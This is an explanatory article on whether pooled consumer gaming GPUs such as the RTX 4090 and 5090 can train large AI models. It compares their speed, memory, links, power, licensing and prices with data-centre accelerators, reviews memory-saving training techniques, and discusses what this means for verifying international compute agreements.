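# Consumer and Gaming GPUs Pooled for Large-Model Training

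## Gaming cards, AI accelerators and what verification means

A gaming card is a graphics card sold to consumers for playing computer games. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 are recent high-end examples. The card's chip, a graphics processing unit (GPU), does the same kind of arithmetic as the much more expensive chips that AI companies use, and a group of cards can share the work of training one AI model. Engineers have only partly worked out how large that model can be and how much the cards' small memories and slow connections limit training. The answers also matter for policy, because the United States restricts sales of AI chips to China but treats gaming cards more leniently, and most proposals for an international agreement on AI would have inspectors count and monitor AI chips but not gaming cards.

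### Why graphics chips suit neural networks

To draw one frame of a game, a computer has to calculate the positions of many points and the colours of many pixels. One pixel's colour mostly doesn't depend on its neighbour's, so a chip can work on thousands of pixels at once. Much of the work is multiplying and adding. For instance, rotating an object on the screen means multiplying the coordinates of each of its corners by a matrix, a small grid of numbers.

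A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image generators, needs nearly the same thing. Each of its layers takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a large matrix of weights (the numbers that the network learns) and passes the result to the next layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, so the layer needs two million operations. Each of the 1,000 outputs can be computed independently of the others.

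A computer's general-purpose processor, the CPU, has a few complex cores that are good at finishing one task quickly. A GPU has many much simpler cores. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Scaling the Silicon* explains that a GPU uses more of its transistors for computation and fewer for the fast local storage that keeps delays short. Recent GPUs also contain tensor cores, circuits that only multiply matrices. Nvidia builds these into both its RTX gaming cards and its AI chips.

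GPUs were used for games before they were used for deep learning. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) attributes the start of the deep-learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to researchers who began training neural networks on GPUs. Chips made specifically for AI followed once there was a market for them.

### Three classes of card

That market now has three relevant tiers. Gaming cards are the cheapest. Workstation cards, such as Nvidia's RTX Pro series, go into desktop computers used by engineers and film studios. They often have the same chip as a gaming card, with more memory. Data-centre accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, go into AI servers and have fast links to other accelerators. They also have high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, describes as stacks of memory placed next to the processor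 to feed it data quickly. Google's TPUs are also in this tier, although they are not graphics chips.

The line between gaming cards and AI accelerators is partly commercial. One test under US export rules is whether a chip is "designed or marketed for use in data centers". *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study by the think tank IAPS, favours keeping that test for now because there is no good technical alternative. The line between AI chips and ordinary CPUs is also blurry. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that designers are adding matrix-multiplying circuits to CPUs. Somebody therefore has to decide what counts as an "AI chip", and a definition that worked for one generation of hardware may fit the next one badly.

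### Training, fine-tuning and inference

Training sets the network's weights. The network uses some data to make a prediction, such as the next word of a text, and the training program measures the error. The program then works backwards through the layers to calculate the gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would have altered that error. An algorithm called the optimizer uses the gradients to adjust every weight slightly. The process repeats with new data a huge number of times.

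Fine-tuning continues this process on an already trained model, usually with a smaller and more specialised dataset. Sastry and colleagues classed it as "enhancement", along with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and wrote in 2024 that enhancement typically takes much less computation than pre-training, the long first training run. Inference means using the finished model to make predictions from input text, without changing its weights.

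Training needs more memory than inference. For inference, a card has to hold the weights and some working data for the text being processed. For training, it also has to hold a gradient for every weight, the two running averages per weight that common optimizers keep, and the intermediate results of every layer, which the backward pass needs.

Training also requires more communication between cards than inference does. In the simplest way of sharing the work, each card holds a copy of the model and processes different data, and then all the cards average their gradients before the next step. For a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, the cards have to combine 14 gigabytes of gradients at every step. If the model is too large for one card, they also have to exchange intermediate results during each step. Inference on a model that fits on one card needs none of this. For this reason,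 Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early and detailed design for checking AI training through chips, accepts that people will be able to run a trained model on consumer GPUs once its weights have leaked. Whether they could have trained the model on such cards remains an open question.

### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single multiplication or addition of two numbers that may have a fractional part. The little layer described above needs two million of them. For a whole language model, the forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). The backward pass takes about twice as many, so training takes roughly 6 FLOP per weight per token. A model with 7 billion weights that learns from a trillion tokens therefore needs about 4 × 10²² FLOP. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained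 with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 240 times as much.

Numerical precision is the number of bits a computer uses for each number. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each, and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Using fewer bits also makes the arithmetic faster but the rounding coarser, so a quoted speed means little without the precision.

Dense throughput is a chip's peak speed on ordinary matrices. Sastry and colleagues use 990 teraFLOP per second for an H100 at 16 bits, where a teraFLOP is a trillion FLOP. Vendors often advertise twice that figure, which applies only when half of a matrix's entries are zeros in a pattern the chip can skip. Training runs rarely benefit from this.

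Chips don't reach the dense peak either, because they wait for memory and for each other. Utilisation is the share of the peak that goes into useful model computation. Sastry and colleagues assume 30% for a large training run, which brings the H100 down to 297 teraFLOP per second.

VRAM is the memory on the card. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), a study that ran workloads on nine models of Nvidia GPU, lists 32 gigabytes for the RTX 5090 and 80 for the standard H100. Memory bandwidth is how fast the processor can read that memory. At 1,000 gigabytes per second, a card needs 14 milliseconds to read the 14-gigabyte model above once. Since the card has to read all of a chatbot's weights to produce each token, one user could get about 70 tokens per second at best, however fast the card does arithmetic.

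A large training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take one H100 about 9.4 million hours at 297 useful teraFLOP per second. Ten thousand H100s would need 39 days.

### Checking an agreement through chips

Suppose several governments agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP without permission. Each will want evidence that the others are complying, and verification is how they get it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses the term for tools and processes that raise one party's confidence in another's compliance, typically by catching violations.

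Searching for a forbidden model is impractical because its weights are a file that anyone can copy. Hardware is easier to track. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual three reasons for monitoring computing power: large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, governments can deny people access to chips but not to ideas, and FLOP can be counted.

Under the scheme, inspectors record each chip as it leaves the factory and keep a directory of who owns it. They visit the owners to check that the chips are where they should be, then check what the chips have been used for. In Shavit's design, software built into the chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory, the owner keeps a record of every training run, and inspectors draw a random sample of chips to see whether the snapshots match the records. Chips that existed before the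 agreement are a separate problem because somebody has to find them first. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think this search would be the first part to fail as the amount of hardware needed for a violation shrinks.

Sometimes the chip count is enough. A company with 1,000 H100s at 30% utilisation can perform about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, just short of the limit, so an inspector who trusts the count wouldn't need to ask what it trains that year. But at 40% utilisation the same chips reach 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the limit, so a careful inspector would assume a better-run cluster than average. The calculation also fails if the company has other hardware that isn't in the directory.

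Much of the more advanced verification technology doesn't exist yet. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as trustworthy on-chip FLOP counters, are also the least mature. Scher and Thiergart are less worried because inspectors with physical access to data centres can often do the same job. That is probably right for data centres but much less reassuring for hardware in private homes, which is one reason designers of verification schemes start with data-centre accelerators.

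Shavit notes that nearly all large training runs use data-centre AI accelerators, and that the buyers are mostly data-centre operators, who can keep records and tolerate inspections. Sastry and colleagues estimate that these accelerators made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips took over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of its most advanced chip packaging in 2025, by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic chips. Inspectors at the memory and packaging plants would therefore see most of the world's AI accelerators but hardly any gaming cards, which use ordinary graphics memory and simpler packaging.

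Shavit also considers it ethically unacceptable, on privacy grounds, to police people's use of their own computers, and he designed his scheme so that it wouldn't need to.

Verification proposals mostly do not cover gaming cards. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them to further research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, defines AI chips as those designed primarily for AI and then names GPUs among them, so it is unclear whether a gaming card counts. Scher and Thiergart warn that if someone could pool gaming GPUs for an effective training run, it would cause major problems for verification, and that the remedy could cause major problems for privacy.

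### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Whether someone could do that is several questions, and people often present a confident answer to one as an answer to the rest.

Sastry and colleagues know of no basic fact that rules out training a large model on gaming cards, either in a dedicated cluster or across many scattered machines, though in 2024 they judged the scattered version infeasible for the time being. Much depends on how large the model is. Many people train small models on a single card, and an agreement with a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would not restrict them.

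Shavit expected training on gaming cards to carry substantial penalties in money and speed, but a government may tolerate a penalty that would ruin a start-up. Scher and Thiergart make this argument about runs split between many data centres, and reckon that a state bent on cheating could easily afford an extra 30%. That figure doesn't cover gaming cards, for which the extra cost could be much higher.

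Demonstrations mislead most easily about scale. If five gaming cards did the useful work of one H100 (a round number for illustration), the 39-day run above would need 50,000 gaming cards. A team that gets eight cards to work together in one server has achieved a real result, but it hasn't shown that 50,000 would work together or that it could buy that many.

Scher and Thiergart expect that whistleblowers or intelligence services would likely detect an attempt to gather consumer hardware on a large scale. They may well be right, but they give the claim only one sentence and don't work through an example. Fifty thousand cards would be easier to spot in one warehouse than spread across several hundred back rooms, though spreading them out would slow communication between them.

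## How a gaming card differs from a data-centre accelerator

At peak speed on the arithmetic that training uses, one H100 is as fast as 4.7 RTX 5090s or six RTX 4090s. The gaming cards are further behind on some other measures, but they have usually been much cheaper relative to their performance.

The table compares three generations of Nvidia's top gaming card with two widely used accelerators and a newer one, Blackwell Ultra. Link speeds are totals for both directions. The accelerators are the versions that mount directly on a server board, and the A100 is the 80-gigabyte model.

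| | Dense 16-bit speed (teraFLOP per second) | VRAM (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Fastest link to another card (GB/s) | Maximum power (W) | US list price at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 71 | 24 | 936 | 113 (NVLink, pairs only) | 350 | $1,499 (September 2020) |
| RTX 4090 | 165 | 24 | 1,008 | 64 (PCIe 4) | 450 | $1,599 (October 2022) |
| RTX 5090 | 210 | 32 | 1,792 | 128 (PCIe 5) | 575 | $1,999 (January 2025) |
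| A100 | 312 | 80 | 2,039 | 600 (NVLink) | 400 | no list price |
| H100 | 989 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 (NVLink) | 700 | no list price |
| Blackwell Ultra | about 2,500 | 288 | 8,000 | 1,800 (NVLink) | 1,400 | no list price |

The speed, memory and power figures for the gaming cards come from Nvidia's paper on the RTX 5090's architecture. Bakita and Anderson (2025), in *The Advantage of the GPU as a Real-Time AI Accelerator*, give the same throughput for the H100 and round its bandwidth up to 3.4 terabytes per second. Nvidia builds Blackwell Ultra by joining two chips so that they work as one processor.

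### Half speed for training arithmetic

To compute each output of a neural-network layer with 4,096 inputs, the tensor cores multiply 4,096 pairs of numbers and add the products to a running total, the accumulator. The numbers being multiplied may have 16 bits each, while the accumulator has either 16 or 32. On GeForce cards, Nvidia's gaming line, 32-bit accumulation runs at half the speed of 16-bit accumulation. Nvidia lists the RTX 4090 at 330.3 teraFLOP per second with 16-bit accumulation and 165.2 with 32-bit, and the RTX 5090 at 419 and 209.5.

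Training normally needs the slower mode because a 16-bit total rounds too coarsely. The standard 16-bit format, FP16, keeps about three significant decimal digits. Between 2,048 and 4,096 it can only represent even numbers, so adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 again. If all 4,096 products equalled 1 and the chip added them one at a time, the total would stop at 2,048, half the correct answer. Real tensor cores add several products at once, so their errors don't follow this exact pattern. Gradients are especially vulnerable because they sum many small contributions. Inference can often tolerate some rounding, but in training the error goes into the weights and affects every later step.

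Many language-model runs use BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a much wider range of values than FP16, but with less precision. Nvidia lists BF16 only with 32-bit accumulation, which runs at the lower speed. With FP16, a programmer might recover some of the speed by summing a few numbers at a time in 16 bits and adding each subtotal to a 32-bit total, but this takes extra steps and care.

The limit is a product decision. The RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, uses the same chip as the RTX 5090, and Nvidia lists it at 503.8 teraFLOP per second in both modes. It has about 11% more active processing units than the 5090 and a 9% faster clock. Together these explain a factor of 1.2 in speed, and the limit explains the remaining factor of two. The RTX 3090 and 4090 also have faster workstation counterparts.

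Nvidia doesn't limit only gaming cards, though, and it doesn't limit them at every precision. It lists the L40, a data-centre card with the RTX 4090's chip, at 181 teraFLOP per second, half the speed of the workstation card with the same number of processing units. The RTX 5090 is limited at 16 and 8 bits but not at 4 bits, where it is slower than the RTX PRO 6000 only by that factor of 1.2. Older 8-bit comparisons also need some caution, because Nvidia gave the RTX 4090's 8-bit speed with 32-bit accumulation as 661 teraFLOP per second in 2022 but as 330 in its later paper.

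*Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes the common claim that the RTX 4090's computing capability is comparable to an A100's. This is true with 16-bit accumulation, where the RTX 4090 peaks at 330 teraFLOPS and the A100 at 312. With the 32-bit accumulation that training normally uses, the RTX 4090 has 53% of the A100's peak.

Even without the limit, a gaming chip wouldn't match an H100. The H100 does almost twice the work of the unrestricted RTX PRO 6000, although its chip is only slightly larger than the RTX 5090's, at 814 square millimetres compared with 750. Part of the gaming chip's area is taken up by graphics circuits, such as ray-tracing units, which are useless for training.

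### Memory

Gaming cards use GDDR, graphics memory whose chips sit on the circuit board around the processor. Its bandwidth is the number of data wires times the speed of each wire. The RTX 5090 has 512 wires that each carry 28 billion bits per second, for a total of 1,792 gigabytes per second. High-bandwidth memory has slower wires but far more of them, over 5,000 on an H100. That many wires are practical only because the memory stacks sit right beside the processor.

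Slower memory is a smaller handicap in training than it looks. The H100 reads memory 1.9 times as fast as the RTX 5090 but calculates 4.7 times as fast. To keep its arithmetic units busy, the H100 has to perform about 295 FLOP for every byte it reads, compared with 164 for the RTX 4090 and 117 for the RTX 5090. The large matrix multiplications in training can exceed all three figures because they use each weight for thousands of tokens at a time. Bandwidth matters more for a chatbot that produces one token at a time for one user, where the RTX 5090 performs well for its list price.

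The more serious shortage is memory capacity. An H100 has two and a half times as much memory as an RTX 5090, and Blackwell Ultra has nine times as much. This too is partly Nvidia's choice, since the RTX PRO 6000 uses the same chip as the RTX 5090, with the same type of memory and the same bandwidth, but has 96 gigabytes. Similarly, the L40 uses the RTX 4090's chip but has 48 gigabytes. Because the chips can support more memory, some Chinese workshops rebuild gaming cards to add it.

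Accelerators also protect their memory with error correction. Electrical faults and stray radiation occasionally flip a stored bit. In a game, that might produce one wrong pixel for a sixtieth of a second. In BF16, flipping the most significant bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.01 into a number with 37 digits, which can wreck a training run unless somebody notices and restarts it from an earlier copy. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the hardware repair a single flipped bit and report many larger faults.

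Nvidia lists error correction for the L40's memory but doesn't mention it for the RTX 4090's. RTX 4090 owners report, however, that the driver has a switch to turn on error correction, which slows the card somewhat. Rare memory errors may never concern one person with eight cards, but they become routine when 50,000 cards run for weeks.

### Links between cards

The RTX 3090's generation was the last in which Nvidia's top gaming cards had NVLink. A bridge joined two cards at 113 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. It couldn't join more than two, so larger groups still depended on PCIe. Nvidia left the connector off the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090.

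That leaves PCIe as the only path between recent cards in one machine. At best, the RTX 4090 gets about a ninth of the A100's link speed, and the RTX 5090 about a seventh of the H100's. Luo and colleagues give a more general figure for PCIe of under 20% of NVLink's speed. The gradients of the 7-billion-weight model from the previous section fill 14 gigabytes. An RTX 4090 needs at least 0.44 seconds to send them over PCIe, compared with 0.03 seconds for an H100 over NVLink. Whether that delay matters depends on how long the cards calculate between exchanges.

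Data-centre accelerators can write directly into one another's memory, but Nvidia's standard driver disables direct transfers over PCIe between recent GeForce cards. The sending card has to copy its data into the host computer's memory, and the receiving card then fetches it. All the cards in the server compete for the same host memory and often for the same PCIe connections.

The restriction on direct transfers between cards is in software, at least for the RTX 4090. In 2024 the tiny corp, a small American maker of AI computers, published a modified version of the open-source part of Nvidia's driver that enabled direct transfers on that card. These transfers bypass host memory, but the data still has to cross PCIe.

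### Power, cooling and size

Matching the peak training speed of one H100 takes 4.7 RTX 5090s. The H100 draws up to 700 watts, while the RTX 5090s draw up to 575 watts each, or about 2,700 in total, nearly four times as much. This ratio matters to inspectors because electricity use is one of the few things about a hidden cluster that someone outside the building can measure.

The gaming chip can run more efficiently than it does in the RTX 5090. Nvidia sells a version of the RTX PRO 6000 that runs the same chip at 300 watts and still reaches 439 teraFLOP per second, slightly more per watt than an H100. The RTX 5090 wastes power because of the accumulation limit and because Nvidia runs the chip at high power to gain a few more frames per second in games.

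Heat also limits how tightly an owner can pack the cards. The L40 is two slots thick and has no fans, so it depends on the server's fans to push air through a row of cards from front to back. Most gaming cards have their own fans, which blow much of the warm air into the case, where the next card draws it in. Many RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 models have coolers three or four slots thick, so eight of them won't fit in a server that spaces its cards two slots apart.

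NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page describes the company's own model as only two slots wide, although it still has to remove 575 watts of heat. Owners of wider cards can mount them on an open frame with extension cables, as cryptocurrency miners did, or pay a conversion workshop to fit narrower coolers. Eight RTX 5090s alone draw 4.6 kilowatts, more than two ordinary American household circuits can supply.

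### The driver licence

A GeForce card normally needs Nvidia's driver, the program through which the operating system controls it. Under the current licence, dated 25 February 2025, people may use GeForce software only on cards they own, and the software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment". The licence also forbids commercial hosting.

Nvidia introduced the restriction in late 2017 with an exception for blockchain processing, which in practice meant cryptocurrency mining. The current licence no longer includes that exception, although Galaxus' *Are AI companies buying gaming graphics cards by the pallet now?* (2026) still repeats it. Nvidia said at the time that it hadn't designed the cards for crowded racks running day and night. HotHardware's *NVIDIA EULA Update Forbids GeForce GPUs In Data Centers* instead points to profit margins, since a GTX 1080 Ti gaming card then cost about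 $700 and a V100 accelerator started at around $8,000. Nvidia also told reporters that research and non-commercial use could continue and that it would deal with violations case by case, but the current licence contains no written exemption for research.

The clause gives Nvidia some power over a company it can identify. A breach ends the licence automatically, and the user must then stop using the driver and delete it. Users also agree to provide information that Nvidia reasonably requests to check compliance. If a dispute continues, Nvidia can go to arbitration in California or ask a court for an order. A company that hopes to buy accelerators from Nvidia has a further reason to comply.

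But the licence covers the software, not the card, so Nvidia can't use it to take the hardware back. It also leaves "datacenter" undefined. Lambda Labs' *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban* pointed this out about the original wording and suggested that a small rack in an office server room shouldn't count. The driver doesn't check what kind of building it is in, either. Vast.ai, a marketplace for rented computers, advertises the card on its *RTX 4090* page. A host may have a separate agreement with Nvidia, so this doesn't prove a breach, but it doesn't suggest strict enforcement.

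Nvidia's licence would give a treaty inspector little help. It is a private contract, and a government secretly pooling cards to break an arms-control agreement is unlikely to comply with it. The licence also has users accept data collection, but describes it only for Windows, and AI servers mostly run Linux.

### Speed and bandwidth per dollar

Gaming cards used to be a bargain for anyone who could accept these limits. Luo and colleagues put the price of an RTX 4090 at roughly 80% below an A100's. The 4090 has 53% of the A100's speed and 49% of its memory bandwidth, so at that price it would provide about 2.6 times the training arithmetic and 2.5 times the bandwidth per dollar.

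The RTX 5090 then rose from a list price of $1,999 to more than $7,500 in autumn 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *This could be your last chance to grab an RTX 5090*. By about mid-November, the cheapest at Newegg, an American online shop, was $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* (2026). Prices were easing in Germany too, where Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026) lists the cheapest card at €7,176 including tax on 30 November, after the same model peaked at €8,899 within the previous two weeks.

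Accelerators have no list price, and what buyers pay depends on the date and the size of the order. The last two columns below therefore show how low the price of an H100 would have to be to match each card on value for money.

| Card and price | Training speed per $1,000 (teraFLOP per second) | Memory bandwidth per $1,000 (GB/s) | H100 price for equal speed per dollar | H100 price for equal bandwidth per dollar |
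|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 at $1,499 (list) | 47 | 624 | $20,800 | $5,400 |
| RTX 4090 at $1,599 (list) | 103 | 630 | $9,600 | $5,300 |
| RTX 5090 at $1,999 (list) | 105 | 896 | $9,400 | $3,700 |
| RTX 5090 at $6,599 (November 2026) | 32 | 272 | $31,200 | $12,300 |

This comparison assumes an H100 costs $30,000, a figure people often quoted when it was new. At list price, the RTX 5090 offered 3.2 times as much training speed per dollar and eight times as much bandwidth per dollar. At $6,599, it offers slightly less training speed per dollar than the H100 but still 2.4 times as much bandwidth per dollar. The price rise therefore removed the gaming card's advantage for training but left much of its advantage for inference. If H100 prices have also risen, the gaming card keeps some of its training advantage.

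The comparison favours the gaming card by leaving out running costs. Matching an H100 with RTX 5090s takes about two extra kilowatts, which adds nearly $1,800 a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour if the cards run at full power. More cards also need more host computers. However, the accelerators' better value doesn't help a buyer who can't get any.

The cards alone for the 50,000-card cluster in the previous section would have cost $100 million at the RTX 5090's list price. Newegg was limiting purchases to one card per customer, and at the November price 50,000 cards would cost $330 million, assuming that such an order didn't push the price up further.

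## Fitting a large model into 24 to 32 gigabytes per card

A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so it fits on an RTX 4090. Training it in the usual way takes 128 gigabytes, even before the program processes any text. Engineers have several ways to close this gap, but most slow training, and a few also lose some accuracy.

### The 16-byte rule

Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, worked out where the memory goes. They assume mixed-precision training, which uses 16 bits for most of the arithmetic and 32 bits where rounding errors would build up, and a popular optimizer called Adam. For each parameter (here, each weight), the computer then stores five numbers:

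- the weight at 16 bits (2 bytes)
- its gradient at 16 bits (2 bytes)
- a second, more exact copy of the weight at 32 bits (4 bytes)
- Adam's running average of the gradient (4 bytes)
- Adam's running average of the squared gradient (4 bytes)

That makes 16 bytes per parameter. The optimizer data, meaning the last three items, accounts for 12 of them.

The program keeps a second, 32-bit copy of each weight because most updates are so small that rounding to 16 bits would erase them. Small updates add up in the 32-bit copy, which the program rounds to 16 bits for the next pass.

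| Parameters | Weights (GB) | Gradients (GB) | Optimizer data (GB) | Total (GB) | 24 GB cards to hold it | 32 GB cards to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 | 16 | 96 | 128 | 6 | 4 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 64 | 384 | 512 | 22 | 16 |
| 70 billion | 140 | 140 | 840 | 1,120 | 47 | 35 |

These card counts leave little or no room for activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Activations take more memory as the model or the amount of text in a batch grows. Rajbhandari and colleagues put activations at 60 gigabytes for a 1.5-billion-parameter model processing 32 sequences of about 1,000 tokens each. Luo and colleagues give 68 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model processing a single sequence of 16,000 tokens.

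Some memory is also wasted because the free space breaks into pieces as a program stores and deletes data of different sizes. In extreme cases, Rajbhandari and colleagues saw training runs fail with over 30% of the memory free because no single piece was big enough.

### Splitting the data across cards

When each card holds a full copy of the model, adding cards speeds up training but doesn't make room for a larger model. ZeRO, which Rajbhandari and colleagues proposed, removes the duplicates in three stages. With eight cards and the 8-billion-parameter model, the first stage cuts the memory per card from 128 gigabytes to 44 by having each card keep the optimizer data for only an eighth of the parameters. Each card updates those parameters and sends the new weights to the others. The second stage also splits the gradients, which brings the memory per card down to 30 gigabytes. The third stage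 splits the weights too, which leaves 16 gigabytes per card, but the cards then have to fetch each layer's weights from one another just before using them and delete them afterwards.

Only the third stage fits on an RTX 4090. An RTX 5090 could hold the 30 gigabytes of the second stage, but would have almost no memory left for activations.

The first two stages of ZeRO add almost no traffic. In ordinary gradient averaging, each card adds up one share of the gradients and then sends the result to all the others. ZeRO sends updated weights in the second step instead, which is the same amount of data. The third stage moves 1.5 times as much, because the cards have to collect the weights once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass. *Elixir* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2022) counts twice the ordinary traffic when the cards also recompute activations, apparently because they fetch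 the weights a third time. The extra traffic slows training modestly over NVLink and much more over PCIe.

Eight RTX 4090s have 192 gigabytes of VRAM in total, so one server can't train a model with more than 12 billion parameters, even with the weights, gradients and optimizer data fully split across its cards. Each added server raises that limit. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that 1,024 cards could hold all of this data for a trillion-parameter model in under 16 gigabytes each, but warned that training it could take over a year on about a thousand of the accelerators then available.

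### Recomputing activations

A program can save only the input to each layer and delete the other activations. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the card reruns that layer's forward pass to recompute them. Since the forward pass accounts for 2 of the 6 FLOP per parameter and token, repeating it adds a third to the arithmetic. In Rajbhandari and colleagues' example, this method reduces the activations from 60 gigabytes to about 8. Huang and colleagues report a drop from 14.9 gigabytes to 1.3 for a model with 4 billion parameters and a small batch.

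Luo and colleagues found that recomputing a layer on an RTX 4090 was 2.37 to 5.75 times faster than reloading its activations from the host computer's memory. Even if the next layer's activations are loaded while the card works on the current one, the card still has to wait, because the transfer takes longer than the work. They therefore recompute everything inside a layer and send only the layer inputs, which are much smaller, to the host.

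### Offloading to host memory

Offloading works better for weights and optimizer data. The host computer keeps the whole model and sends the card one layer at a time, transferring the next layer while the card processes the current one. The card then only needs room for about two layers and the activations of one. If each layer has enough tokens to process, the transfer finishes before the card needs the data.

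Data moved to the host still takes up the same amount of memory. Luo and colleagues' system needs about 20 bytes of host memory per parameter, because it keeps gradients at 32 bits as well as 16. They measured a minimum of 161 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model and 653 gigabytes for a 32-billion-parameter model. These amounts are normal for a large server but far more than a gaming PC has.

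The host's CPU usually takes over the optimizer step as well, since sending all the optimizer data to the card and back would be slow. For 32 billion parameters, the CPU has to read and rewrite 384 gigabytes of optimizer data at every step. Luo and colleagues say this takes 9.6 seconds, citing a 2021 paper on offloading rather than their own measurement.

How much the 9.6-second wait for the CPU matters depends on the batch size. In Luo and colleagues' tests of the 32-billion-parameter model, each step covers about 262,000 tokens. Eight RTX 4090s running at half their peak 16-bit speed would need about 76 seconds to process them, so the wait would add roughly an eighth. The cards can avoid the wait by starting the next step with weights that are one update old. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work that found no harm from this, but it changes the training slightly.

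Schultheis and Alistarh (2025), in *LLMQ*, point out that recent gaming cards already have to send data to each other through the host's memory. Keeping the weights there therefore saves VRAM without adding traffic.

### Fewer bits per number

LLMQ, a training program for gaming cards, also stores the optimizer data at 16 bits instead of 32. This again makes tiny updates vanish, so the program rounds up or down at random. The next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.008, so a weight of 1.001 becomes 1.008 about one time in eight and 1 otherwise, which preserves the small updates on average.

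Schultheis and Alistarh show what each measure contributes on an RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range card with 16 gigabytes. The basic program could train a model with half a billion parameters but ran out of memory at 1.5 billion. Recomputing activations and storing optimizer data at 16 bits let it train the 1.5-billion model. Moving the optimizer data and the main copy of the weights to the host allowed 3 billion, and moving the gradients too allowed 7 billion. By their count, the host then needs 54 gigabytes of memory, about the limit of a high-end gaming PC.

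LLMQ also does most of its matrix multiplication at 8 bits, which made a 7-billion-parameter model train 59% faster on an RTX 4090 than at 16 bits. This doesn't necessarily save memory. When the program recomputes whole layers, 8-bit training uses more memory than 16-bit training because the conversions need extra working space.

Schultheis and Alistarh trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens at 8 bits, and its error closely followed that of a 16-bit run. They used larger models only for speed tests and fine-tuning. They acknowledge that low precision sometimes works in short runs but fails in long ones.

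Gaming cards gain even more from 4-bit arithmetic. The RTX 5090's 4-bit peak is 1,676 teraFLOP per second, eight times its 16-bit training speed, because Nvidia doesn't apply the accumulation limit at 4 bits. The B200, an accelerator of the same generation, speeds up only fourfold. One B200 matches almost 11 RTX 5090s at 16 bits but only 5.4 at 4 bits.

Four bits can represent at most 16 values. Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the RTX 5090, let each small group of numbers share a scale factor, so that the 16 values cover the range that group needs. Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Quartet*, used such a format for all the large matrix multiplications. On an RTX 5090, the layers containing these multiplications trained up to about 1.8 times as fast as at 8 bits and 2.6 times as fast as at 16, but accuracy fell. In their fit to very small models, a model trained at 4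 bits does about as well as an 8-bit model with 64% as many parameters. They argue that the extra speed can be used to train a larger model that makes up for the lost accuracy.

A successor, *Quartet II* (Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues, 2026), narrows the accuracy gap with a better way of rounding gradients. Its model of 1.9 billion parameters, trained on 38 billion tokens, had an error 1.44% above that of 16-bit training. *Optimizing Large Language Model Training Using FP4 Quantization* (2025) describes another 4-bit method that roughly matched 16-bit accuracy with models of up to 13 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. These results are encouraging, but large modern runs use trillions of tokens.

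Panferov and colleagues also timed complete training on one RTX 5090. Speed rose from 28,000 to 52,000 tokens per second, well short of the factor of eight, partly because much of the work still ran at higher precision. Their largest model on that card had 1.1 billion parameters, while LLMQ, by offloading, can train a model with 14 billion on an RTX 4090, which has less memory.

### GaLore and LoRA

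Two other methods shrink the optimizer data by simplifying the updates. Both use low-rank matrices, which a program can store as the product of two thin ones, so people often mention them together, but they serve very different purposes.

GaLore trains all the weights but compresses their gradients. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, or 16.8 million weights, Adam normally stores two running averages per weight, which is 33.6 million numbers. GaLore might describe the gradient using only the 1,024 directions that capture most of it, which takes 4.2 million numbers. Adam then stores 8.4 million averages, and the directions themselves take another 4.2 million numbers, for a total of 12.6 million. The program expands each update to full size before applying it to the weights. It chooses new directions from time to time, so the weights can change in any way over a long run.

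*GaLore* (2024) reports a total of 22 gigabytes for training a 7-billion-parameter model, which just fits in an RTX 4090's memory without offloading. The method starts from 8-bit optimizer data and saves another 9.6 gigabytes by compressing gradients. It saves a further 13.5 gigabytes by updating each layer as soon as its gradient is ready, then deleting the gradient. But the 22 gigabytes allow only up to 500 tokens at a time, whereas LLMQ's tests used about 500,000 per step. A program can combine small batches into a large one by adding up their gradients, but then it has to keep those gradients, at least in compressed form.

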